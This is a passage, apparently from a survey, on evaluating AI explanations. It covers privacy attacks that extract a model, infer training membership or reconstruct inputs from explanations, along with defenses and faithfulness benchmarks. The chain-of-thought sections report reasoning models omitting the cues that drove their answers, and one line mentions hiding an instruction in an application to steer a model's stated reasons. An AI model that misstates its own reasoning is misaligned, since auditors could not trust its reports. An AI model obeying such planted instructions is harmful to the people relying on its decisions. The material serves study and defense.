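For larger networks, the attacker trained a copy to match both the model's outputs and its gradients. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries, which return only the model's output. On color photographs, the same design needed 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 label queries. For two bigger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when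 the attacker tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18. SmoothGrad's averaged gradients were about as useful to the attacker as plain ones, so smoothing an explanation for readability didn't protect the model.

An attack may still need many queries after a tenfold reduction. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues review, the attacker had no suitable images and had to generate them. Gradients reduced the number of queries needed to make an 81% accurate copy from 20 million to 2.5 million.

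Counterfactuals help someone reproduce a model because they mark where its decision changes. The Euclidean counterfactual for the refused applicant raised income by 0.08, raised savings by 0.05 and cut debt by 0.10. These changes are in the same proportion as the bank's weights, so together with the point where the decision changes, they are enough to reproduce every decision the bank makes.

Copying a real model takes more queries. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, copied a neural network that predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. The attacker knew each feature's distribution but not how the features were related. After 1,000 queries, each returning a prediction and a counterfactual, the copy agreed with the network on about 93% of new cases. When the attacker didn't know the distributions, the copy agreed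 on about 84% to 86%.

The comparison with an ordinary attack may overstate how much the counterfactuals helped. Aïvodji and colleagues report that 8,059 queries without counterfactuals produced a copy with only 81% agreement. That copy predicted people's incomes correctly 76% of the time, which is also the share of people in the dataset who earn $50,000 or less, so it may have learned to put everyone in that group. The 93% figure is good evidence that copying works, but counterfactuals might have added much less to a better-trained baseline.

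How closely an attacker can copy a model also depends on how the service generates its counterfactuals. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) compares six generators on home-equity loan data. After 200 queries, the stronger of two attacks produced copies that agreed with the original model 95% or 96% of the time for five generators, but only 82% for C-CHVAE, which looks for counterfactuals that resemble real customers. Many generators place their counterfactuals well inside the approved region, where they reveal less about the exact boundary.

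LIME and SHAP can show an attacker which features are worth varying. One attack in the systematization used 100 queries to closely copy a logistic regression on breast cancer data. The same approach failed on images when the explanations scored individual pixels. Another attack, on decision trees and random forests, used the closest possible counterfactuals to recover a model that behaved identically to the original on every input.

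### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership attacks work because many models behave differently on their training examples. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from those examples, so the output near them is flatter and the gradient smaller. Shokri and colleagues labeled a record a member if its attributions varied little from feature to feature. This worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170. On two datasets with far fewer features, census incomes and diabetic patients, it did no better than guessing.

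The difference fits with how much each model had memorized. The model for the large hospital dataset was 98% accurate on its training data and 52% on new records, while the census model scored 85% on both. But memorization wasn't enough for the attack to work. It also failed on photographs that the models had clearly memorized, because gradients varied so much between photographs that the signal disappeared.

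Counterfactuals allow a similar test. If training pushes the boundary away from members, they should need larger changes to reach it. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) tested this in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, using one counterfactual per person. On census incomes and diabetic patients, the results were again close to chance. On home-equity loans, the best attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 68% of the time, but there members were closer to their counterfactuals, not further away. That attack used C-CHVAE, the generator that was least helpful for copying a model on the same kind of data. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that C-CHVAE's generative model produces examples resembling its training data. A bank that chose C-CHVAE to make its model harder to copy might therefore make it easier to tell which customers were in the training data.

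### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose two attackers each have a list of 20,000 people, half of whom were in the training data:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 6,000 of 10,000 | 500 of 10,000 |
| Non-members flagged | 4,000 of 10,000 | 10 of 10,000 |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 52.45% |
| Share of flagged people who are members | 60% | 98% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members flagged and the share of non-members not flagged. Attack B scores barely better than random guessing on this measure, yet nearly all of the 510 people it flags are members. Attack A gives its user little reason to believe that any particular person it flags is a member. The gap grows when members are rare. If one person in 100 had been in the training data, about 34% of the people flagged by B would be members, against 1.5% of those flagged by A.

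Researchers therefore fix a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members flagged, and report the true-positive rate, the share of members flagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Attack B has a true-positive rate of 5%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. In the home-equity experiment, the best attack had a true-positive rate of 5.13% at a false-positive rate of 1%, so on a list with equal numbers of members and non-members, about 84% of the names it flagged would belong to members.

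*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison by this measure, covering 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. The attacker uses only the explanation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the attack's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives ranged from 0.95% for Grad-CAM to 45.44% for the rule-based method Anchors. The rate was 5.04% for SHAP and 10.26% for LIME.

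Most real attackers would probably achieve lower rates than these. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack with 20 random seeds and kept the best result. They also trained the attacks on members and non-members from different sources. When both came from the same source, the rates for the seven methods tested were between 0.07% and 0.52%, close to guessing. They argue that the two groups often differ in practice, but an attack can then succeed partly by recognizing where an image came from, whether or not the model trained on it. Because the attacker never sees the prediction, the rates also don't measure how much an explanation leaks beyond what the prediction already reveals.

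### Reconstructing a private input

The competitor could work out a person's savings from the explanation of that person's own file, even if the person was not in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that sends invented files to a service to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, then uses that relationship to infer a victim's figures from a leaked report. Researchers demonstrated the attack on tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. For linear regression with exact Shapley values, the reconstruction is exact. In the loan example, an attacker who knows that average savings are 0.4 can recover the applicant's savings from SHAP's attribution of 0.05 by calculating 0.05/0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5.

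The attack recovered important features more reliably, probably because any error in an attribution is divided by the feature's weight. In the loan formula, if the letter rounds attributions to one decimal place, the recovered debt can be off by up to 0.05 and the recovered savings by up to 0.1. For a feature with a weight of 0.05, the error could be as large as 1, which is the feature's entire range.

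Leaving a sensitive feature out of the model doesn't necessarily keep it private. In another study from the systematization, attackers inferred race or sex from attributions even when the model never received that feature, because other features correlated with it. Saliency maps helped attackers rebuild images because the maps preserve each image's layout.

Explanations leak data most directly when they show the training records that most influenced a prediction. Shokri and colleagues recovered almost the entire training set this way on data with many features, and found that records from minorities were at particular risk. Yet in one of the user studies, examples were the type of explanation that helped people resist wrong advice.

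### What each defense protects

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a result. A procedure $A$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Developers usually apply a slightly looser version during training, by limiting each example's influence on the parameters and adding noise. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the procedure that produces counterfactuals satisfies the strict version, no membership attack can have a balanced accuracy above

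$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - e^{-\varepsilon}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is about 55%. With $\varepsilon = 8$ it is 99.98%, no real limit at all.

An explanation computed only from a privately trained model has the same privacy guarantee as the model. The guarantee doesn't cover other private data that the explanation method uses, such as SHAP's background sample. It also doesn't protect a new applicant's file or stop anyone from copying the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that private training can lower accuracy and move the decision boundary, which may make the advice given to refused applicants harder to follow.

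Ben Hmida and colleagues compared private training with changes to the explanations themselves. For methods with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leaked less. With SHAP and LIME, for instance, dividing the image into fewer and larger segments gives a coarser and more private explanation. For the others, they capped extreme attributions, set weak ones to zero and added noise. The table gives true-positive rates on CIFAR-10 at 0.1% false positives:

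| Method | No defense | Changed explanation | Private training ($\varepsilon = 8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5.24% | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.88% | 0.34% | 0.70% |
| SHAP | 5.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| ProtoDash (shows examples) | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |
| Anchors | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |

Private training reduced the model's performance by 10% on this dataset, while changing the explanations didn't affect the model. Private training hardly helped with ProtoDash, perhaps because ProtoDash picks its examples from a dataset that the training procedure doesn't protect.

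The harm to the explanations is much less clear. Ben Hmida and colleagues report an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%, but they measured usefulness by stability under small changes to the input. On traffic signs, adding random noise to gradient maps improved this score by 88%. Noise cannot make a map describe the model better, so the score does not measure fidelity. The researchers considered a fidelity measure but dropped it because its values were inconsistent across methods. An attacker who can request the same explanation many times may also be able to average out the noise.

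*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) tests defenses against attribute inference, which threatens a system's users as well as the people in its training data. The defenses were replacing the training data with synthetic records, training with differential privacy, and adding noise to the finished explanations. The explanations came from Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME. In the best case, the risk fell by 49.47% while the model remained useful and the explanations kept their quality.

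Coarser outputs can protect the applicant without protecting the bank. Rounding the refused applicant's attributions to one decimal place blurs the private figures, but the attributions no longer add up to the score. An attacker can still recover the bank's exact weights by submitting a file with a 1 for every feature, because the rounded attributions are the weights themselves (0.8, 0.5 and −1.0).

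Access limits don't reduce the explanation's fidelity, but they work only against attackers who need many queries. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their attack needs few queries, which can be sent all at once and could be spread over several accounts. In *SoK*, an earlier review of explainable machine learning in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) note that users and adversaries interact with explanations in similar ways but with opposite intentions. A bank monitoring its service would have trouble telling them apart. For stolen letters, the useful measures are ordinary ones, such as encrypting stored reports, restricting who can open them and deleting them on time.

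### Good advice also helps attackers

Several options are more useful to a refused applicant than one, since someone who can't cut their debt may be able to save more. Suppose the bank's letter offers three: cut debt by 0.19, raise income by 0.2375 or raise savings by 0.38. Each option gives a point on the boundary between refusal and approval. The loan model has three features and its boundary is a flat plane, so these three points are enough to work out the bank's entire decision rule. A feature with a larger weight needs a smaller change, so dividing 0.19 by each change gives the weights, which are 0.8 for income, 0.5 for savings and 1 for debt.

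Aïvodji and colleagues found the same conflict with their neural networks. Copies improved when the service returned more counterfactuals per query. They also improved when the service put more weight on making the counterfactuals close to the original input and different from each other, two qualities that make advice practical for applicants.

A service can make its counterfactuals less exact. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues cite, a generator trained with differential privacy reduced copying to nearly the level possible without counterfactuals, though the advice became less useful. The bank could also offer each applicant only one option, but three refused applicants, or one attacker with three accounts, could pool their letters and usually recover the same plane. For a model this simple, the restriction takes two of the three options away from every honest applicant, while an attacker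 needs two more applications.

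## Applying the same criteria to explanations from language models

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which reads each application and writes its decision as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The refused applicant can now ask the model to generate an explanation. Unlike an explanation from LIME or SHAP, which is computed from a model's behavior, this explanation is itself part of the model's behavior, so it needs checking as much as the decision does.

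Researchers use three main kinds of explanation for language models. Stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Because each new token depends on the text so far, this reasoning can influence the answer, unlike a justification added afterward. Attributions over the prompt score each input token, using the methods already described. The third kind describes features and circuits inside the network. A feature is a pattern of activity that a researcher can label, for example as "mentions of debt", and a circuit is a set of connections that together carry out a task.

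### Planting a cue in the prompt

In the best-known fidelity test for stated reasoning, researchers ask a model a question, then repeat it with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favors option C. If the model switches its answer to C, the cue probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue.

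For example, the bank could add the note "The branch manager would refuse this one" to 1,000 applications that its language model approved. Suppose 120 approvals become refusals, and the model's reasoning mentions the note in 40 of them, or 33%. Some decisions would change even without the note, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If 20 approvals become refusals when the bank reruns the original applications, the note caused only about 100 of the 120 refusals, and the rate is closer to 40%.

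In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models often left out what had driven their answers, mentioning it as little as 25% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figure may not describe current systems.

A 2026 follow-up by Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Words related to the cue appeared in 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A user who reads only the answer would therefore usually miss the cue, even when the model had written about it in its thinking.

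The 87.5% doesn't show that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025, because the models were different and Young counted keywords. A model that writes "The user suggests C, but I'll work it out myself" and then answers C gets credit for mentioning the cue, even though it denies being influenced by it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but that comparison covered only one kind of cue, a user's opinion, on one set of questions.

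### What the cue test misses

A high score shows only that the model reports planted cues. Its reasoning could mention the manager's note and still misstate how much the applicant's income mattered. The test also excludes the 880 files where the decision stayed the same, although the note may have affected the reasoning there too.

A low score is stronger evidence, but an explanation that omits a cue isn't always false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis made up of six papers, cites later work suggesting that a model may give an incomplete explanation, leaving out an influential cue, because its reasoning budget was limited. A refusal letter that mentions only debt is incomplete in the same way.

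In other tests, researchers cut the model's reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after they remove most of the reasoning, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning. But an unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is ambiguous, because the model may have used the reasoning and corrected the mistake.

Another test tries to erase the knowledge in a reasoning step from the model's parameters. If the answer then changes, the model presumably relied on that knowledge. However, Sun notes that erasing irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the score substantially, so the procedure may be damaging the model more generally.

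Sun tested whether six such measures capture the same property. The model wrote several chains of reasoning for each question, and Sun used one measure to select the most and least faithful, then trained the model to favor the more faithful ones. If the measures capture the same property, training on one should have improved scores on the others. Across three models and two sets of questions, training on the erasure measure brought the most consistent gains, while gains on one of the cue and editing measures usually didn't carry over to the rest.

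Sun concludes that the measures capture different things, which fits the disagreement among fidelity measures for attributions. But the gains might also fail to transfer because training exploited a quirk of one measure, which could happen even if all six were meant to measure the same property.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to someone watching for problems. If the bank's model writes that it refused an applicant to please the manager, that is good evidence even if the model usually omits such motives. If the reasoning for each affected decision has an independent 25% chance of mentioning the motive, an auditor who reads ten of them has a 94% chance of seeing at least one mention. The chances would not be independent if the model consistently omitted one particular motive. Reasoning can also contain steps that the answer depends on, such as the intermediate results of a long calculation,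 while leaving out why the model chose that approach.

Some researchers measure monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect what matters from a model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors, and that monitorability varies sharply between model families.

### Attributions over the prompt

Deletion tests work on prompts with little change, but the analyst has to choose what to explain. A 200-token answer involves 200 predictions, each with its own attributions. Single tokens may also be too small a unit. To check a claim about Los Angeles County, a model may need to match that name with "the most populous county in the USA" in a source, and a list of individually important words cannot show that match. Sun found that attributions to pairs of phrases did better than attributions to single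 tokens on most properties, including agreement with human annotators, but worse on comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the text identified as important is removed.

Language models also allow attributions to be tested against a known answer. In one of Sun's examples, the model's own knowledge gives a capital city as Havana, but a passage in the prompt gives it as Accra. If the model answers "Accra", it must have used the passage, and a good attribution should identify the passage as the source. Across four datasets and five models, gradient-based methods did this poorly. Sun's new method, which uses the attention weights of selected parts of the network, did best in most cases. The length of the passage and the position of the relevant text within it affected every method, so moving a paragraph could change the explanation.

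### Scoring internal features

At each layer, a language model turns a token into a list of numbers called activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google that researchers often study, uses 2,304 of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite this list $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a much larger dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{minimizing } \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

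The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the strengths $z_j$ at zero. Researchers hope each direction will match one concept, but they have to test this indirectly because nobody knows the model's true concepts.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures and applies them to more than 200 autoencoders. In one, a language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, then predicts which of 14 new passages will also activate it. Another, sparse probing, tests whether one or a few features are enough to recognize a concept such as a profession. A third, RAVEL, edits features to make the model place Paris in Japan and tests whether it still gives French as the language of Paris.

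The designs that reconstructed activations best were often not the best on other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, were slightly worse at reconstruction but clearly better at separating concepts.

Some scores are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. One widely used autoencoder scored 84% on the description test, but 10 of the test's 14 passages are random. If none of those activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time.

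Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried a tougher baseline, in the spirit of the randomization tests for saliency maps. They trained autoencoders while holding some parts at or near their random starting values:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
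| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that high scores don't prove an autoencoder has found the model's concepts. But the partly random versions still learned a lot, so the results don't show that random directions work just as well. In the mildest version, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction starts with a cosine similarity of about 0 to a concept, and a turn of that size can raise it to 0.6.

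Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data avoids this objection. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

The measures also need testing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures used in SAEBench, partly with artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Two of the six remove selected features and check whether this impairs only the intended concept. On one, spurious correlation removal, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. On the other, targeted probe perturbation, the average score at one setting was 0.094, but two autoencoders' scores had to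 differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably separate them. At some settings, scores on both measures fell as training continued.

Chanin recommends dropping both measures. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka autoencoders but doesn't overturn it, because they also led on sparse probing and RAVEL. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit, though even it separated similar designs poorly.

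Simpler tools often work better in practice. Chanin cites studies in which plain logistic regression on the activations recognized concepts better than autoencoder features did, and in which prompting changed a model's behavior more effectively. An engineer who already knows which concept to look for may therefore not need an autoencoder. Its main advantage would be revealing concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a test with a fixed list of concepts cannot measure.

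### Scoring circuits and variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests explanations by intervening in the network. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit $C$, researchers replace the activity everywhere else in the network $N$ with the activity from a sentence that has a different answer. Fidelity is then

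$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer and $\varnothing$ is a circuit with nothing in it. If the preference is 5 for the full network, 1 for the empty circuit and 4.6 for the proposed one, fidelity is 3.6/4 = 0.9. The benchmark averages the gap between $f$ and 1 over many circuit sizes, so lower is better.

On this sentence task in GPT-2, a small older model, random circuits scored 0.75, while a method that uses Integrated Gradients to score connections reached 0.03 (lower is better). On harder science questions in a larger model, random circuits scored 0.74 and the best result was 0.18. These are large improvements over chance, and much clearer than those for autoencoders.

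Results were more mixed on a network with a known circuit. The best method ranked a real connection above an irrelevant one 81% of the time. Exact patching, which changes one connection at a time and records the effect, did so only 28% of the time, worse than guessing, though it had one of the best scores on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave this slow method too few examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when several connections change together. Deletion tests had the same problem with the bank that refuses anyone with either a high debt or a past default.

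*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares later entries to the benchmark, which made some progress by averaging several methods or dropping connections with inconsistent effects. Lower scores are better, and those on the easier tasks were already near zero, which left little room to improve. One new method did well on most tasks but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where an older method had scored 0.09.

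The benchmark's other half asks where a model stores a particular quantity. If a model adds numbers by carrying the one, researchers should be able to find the carry and change it. They run 17 + 25, insert the supposed carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, and check whether the answer changes from 42 to 32. The table gives average success rates across the layers of Llama-3.1:

| Method | Answer to a science question | Position of that answer | Carry in addition |
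|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the task | 88% | 74% | 54% |
| Selected single activations | 85% | 69% | 47% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 74% | 55% | 38% |

Autoencoder features did worse than the raw activations they were meant to clarify. The top method had an advantage because it was trained directly on the score. The methods may have scored low on the carry because the model adds numbers without using one.

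### Stability, coverage and security

Repeated runs are as informative for language models as for LIME, but overlap scores need adapting because two chains of reasoning can share few words and give the same reason, or differ only by a "not" and contradict each other. Autoencoders add another source of variation because they must themselves be trained. Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of features reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed.

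Coverage is almost useless for evaluating stated reasoning, because a language model can produce a reason for any decision. It is more useful for autoencoders. An autoencoder that explains 85% of the variance leaves 15% unexplained, and that 15% may matter to the decision.

The definitions of robustness to attack and leakage still apply, but attackers have new methods. An applicant could hide an instruction in the application telling the model which reasons to give. The model's stated reasoning could also leak private data by quoting it. An attacker would then not need the division that recovered savings from a SHAP value.

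### Explanations, evidence and trust

The same measures of reliance work for language models, since people can follow or reject a model's advice like any other. *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier, gave 208 people eight claims each, with a language model's verdict and its level of certainty. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Everyone could open two passages of evidence before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research.

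Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Neither the type of explanation nor having one at all made a significant difference. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of decisions, more than any other source, and explanations in 52%. Written explanations may have replaced some checking, though. Of the participants without one, 83% opened all the evidence passages, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

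People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, accounting for 7% and 8% of the variation. Sun, whose thesis includes this experiment, describes the first as a correlation with reliance, but the questionnaire measured trust. Participants filled it in after the task, so distrust may have led them to check the evidence, as one participant reported ("I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed"), or the evidence may have exposed errors that lowered their trust.

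The reported link between trust and following the advice is also problematic, because it was positive overall but negative within each group. That could happen only if the groups differed greatly in how often they followed the advice, but the type of explanation accounted for less than 2% of that variation. Some of the reported signs are therefore probably wrong. The participants' comments support the reported link between distrust and evidence, but that finding needs to be replicated.

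The experiment also made checking unusually worthwhile and easy, because half the verdicts were wrong and the evidence was one click away on the same screen. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people followed only 10% to 28% of them.

### Why fluent reasons are easy to believe

Fluent text makes it easier to mistake plausibility for fidelity. A heatmap that highlights the background of a photograph looks odd, which gives the user a reason to investigate. Language models learn from text written by people, so their explanations tend to resemble reasons a person would give, regardless of what the network computed. The applicant who reads "We refused your application because your debt is high relative to your income" sees no sign that the manager's note decided the outcome.

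Sun's experiments suggest that readers may even prefer the less faithful text. Two methods explained a fact-checking model's uncertainty using phrases from the claim and evidence that had influenced it. One listed the phrases in the prompt, while the other steered the model's attention toward them. The steered explanations were more faithful, but people rated the prompted ones more helpful. In the training experiment, improving fidelity on the erasure measure changed the text only slightly, so a reader would have had trouble noticing the improvement.

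Turning a stated reason into a prediction makes it easier to test. If the model gives the applicant's debt as the reason for a refusal, the bank can lower the debt in the file, leave the manager's note in place and ask again several times. If the refusals continue, debt alone does not explain them.

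## Why the measures resist a common taxonomy

The bank could now collect dozens of scores for its explanations, but it couldn't tell from their names which ones measure the same quality. "Completeness" alone has at least four meanings. For Warnecke and colleagues, a method is complete if it gives a usable explanation for every input. For Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, attributions are complete if they sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for how much of the model's behavior an explanation describes. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses it for the range of inputs over which an explanation should match the model.

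The loan formula shows how much these meanings differ. Its gradient, (0.8, 0.5, −1.0), is complete in three of the four senses because it exists for every applicant, describes the whole formula and holds over the whole range of inputs. It fails the remaining sense, which requires the attributions to sum to the score, because its numbers sum to 0.30 while the refused applicant's score is −0.19. A useless method that attributed every applicant's entire score to savings would meet that requirement.

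Switching to another word doesn't help much. "Coverage" is a synonym for completeness in the 2021 taxonomy, where it means the range of inputs. In VXAI, the framework of Dembinsky and colleagues, it means that every input gets an explanation. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of criteria based on legal practice, in which coverage means whether an explanation is local or global. "Efficiency" in VXAI mainly refers to the use of computing resources. But in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which follows game theory's vocabulary, it means that Shapley values sum to the output.

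"Robustness" causes more serious confusion. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that one paper may call a property robustness while another calls it stability or even fidelity. Some authors also use the word to mean resistance to accidental changes, and others to mean resistance to deliberate attacks. A test on randomly chosen nearby inputs can miss the rare input that an attacker would look for, so a bank that reads "robust" in a paper has to check whether the tests included a search for such inputs.

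### Four schemes side by side

Several groups have tried to organize the terms. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 361 papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, one in three supported it only with examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested it on users. To encourage more thorough evaluation, Nauta's group defined twelve properties, called the Co-12 because their names all begin with "Co". Six concern an explanation's content, three its presentation, and three its user.

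Quantus, a software toolkit by Hedström and others, sorts its measures into six categories. Other papers have adopted these categories, including *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images.

*Building a Benchmark Framework for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Canha, 2022) merges 60 properties found in the literature into ten. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (Canha, Kubler and colleagues, 2025) arranges formally defined properties in a hierarchy and applies them to LIME and SHAP. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues build on the 2025 framework and list eleven properties, while VXAI has seven.

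| Quality | Co-12 | Quantus | Canha and colleagues | VXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Correctness, completeness | Faithfulness, randomization | Fidelity, faithfulness | Fidelity |
| Plausibility | Coherence | Localization | Truthfulness | Plausibility |
| Stability across repeated runs | Consistency | None | Stability | Consistency |
| Stability across similar inputs | Continuity | Robustness | Stability | Continuity |
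| Robustness to attack | Not separate | Not separate | Not separate | Continuity |
| Coverage | None | None | Representativeness, in part | Coverage |
| Sparsity | Compactness, covariate complexity | Complexity | Selectivity | Parsimony |
| Different explanations for different cases | Contrastivity | None | Contrastivity | Plausibility |
| Computing cost | None | None | Speed | Efficiency |
| Format, user control, stated certainty | Composition, controllability, confidence | None | Structure, interactivity, (un)certainty | None |
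| Relevance to the user's needs | Context | None | None | Plausibility, in part |
| Leakage | None | None | None | None |

Quantus's sixth category, "axiomatic", groups tests that check formal properties, such as whether attributions sum to the output. The table omits it because it isn't a quality. "Randomization" and "localization" also describe how a test works. Quantus therefore sorts some measures by what they test and others by how they test it, and Dembinsky and colleagues had to reassign the axiomatic measures one by one.

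Terms in the same row can still differ. Nauta and colleagues divide fidelity into correctness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). An explanation that names only the applicant's debt would be correct but incomplete. Dembinsky and colleagues merge the two because an explanation that omits an important feature also misrepresents the model, and because it is hard to test one without the other.

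Canha divides fidelity differently, using "fidelity" for whether a surrogate gives the same outputs as the model and "faithfulness" for whether the explanation reflects how the model arrives at them. If postcode closely follows debt in the bank's files, a tree that splits on postcode has high fidelity and low faithfulness. The 79% agreement between the one-question tree and the loan model is therefore called "output-completeness" in the Co-12, "fidelity" by Canha, and "output faithfulness" in VXAI.

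Even within the coverage row, researchers disagree about what counts as coverage. Dembinsky and colleagues consider it trivially satisfied if an explanation exists. By that standard, SHAP covered the harmless Android app for which it scored every feature zero. Warnecke and colleagues considered this a failure because an analyst could do nothing with the result.

The schemes also differ on what a good method should do. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Nauta and colleagues' consistency criterion says that a method using only inputs and outputs should give both networks the same explanation, and they cite an argument for extending this to white-box methods, which use a network's internals. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the requirement because models with the same outputs can work in very different ways. A white-box method that reported the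 difference might therefore score lower on consistency in one scheme and higher on fidelity in the other.

### When two qualities share a formula

Contrastivity has the opposite problem, since researchers can measure it with almost the same formula as stability. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use

$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{|f(x)-f(x')|+\delta}$$

for both. Here $\phi$ is the attribution, $f$ is the model's output and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When $x'$ is a slightly disturbed copy of $x$, they call the result sensitivity, and lower is better. When $x'$ lies on the other side of the decision boundary, they call it contrastivity, and higher is better.

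The loan model's gradient scores 0 on both measures, which is the best possible score for stability and the worst for contrastivity. VXAI counts contrastivity toward plausibility, on the grounds that people expect different cases to have different explanations. This classification at least makes clear that a low contrastivity score needn't mean the explanation is wrong.

The same conflict appears on real data. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they fill in absent features. The version with the best average rank for contrastivity (1.47) had the worst for sensitivity (6.77), and the version with the best for sensitivity (2.81) had the worst for contrastivity (6.09). Naming the two qualities separately in a taxonomy doesn't make one method good at both.

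### How VXAI sorts 362 papers

VXAI is the broadest of the four schemes, and the search behind it shows how scattered the measures are. A simple keyword search wasn't practical because researchers usually introduce a measure inside a paper about a new explanation method and have no common vocabulary for it. Dembinsky and colleagues instead searched three databases for surveys in January 2025, then followed the references back to the papers that first proposed each measure. They looked at 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept 362. Of those, 317 came from following references, 39 from a manual search and only six directly from the database search.

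These papers contained more than 400 measures, many of them minor variants of each other. Dembinsky and colleagues merged them into 41 groups and left out four measures that they considered flawed or unrelated to any of their qualities. They then classified each group in three ways: by the qualities it tests, by the types of explanation it suits, and by how far the evaluator has to intervene. The five explanation types are attributions, concepts, examples (which include counterfactuals), surrogates and text. The five levels of intervention are:

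| What the evaluator does | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the explanation and the input | 13 | Counting the features named |
| Also observes the model | 13 | Checking that a counterfactual changes the output |
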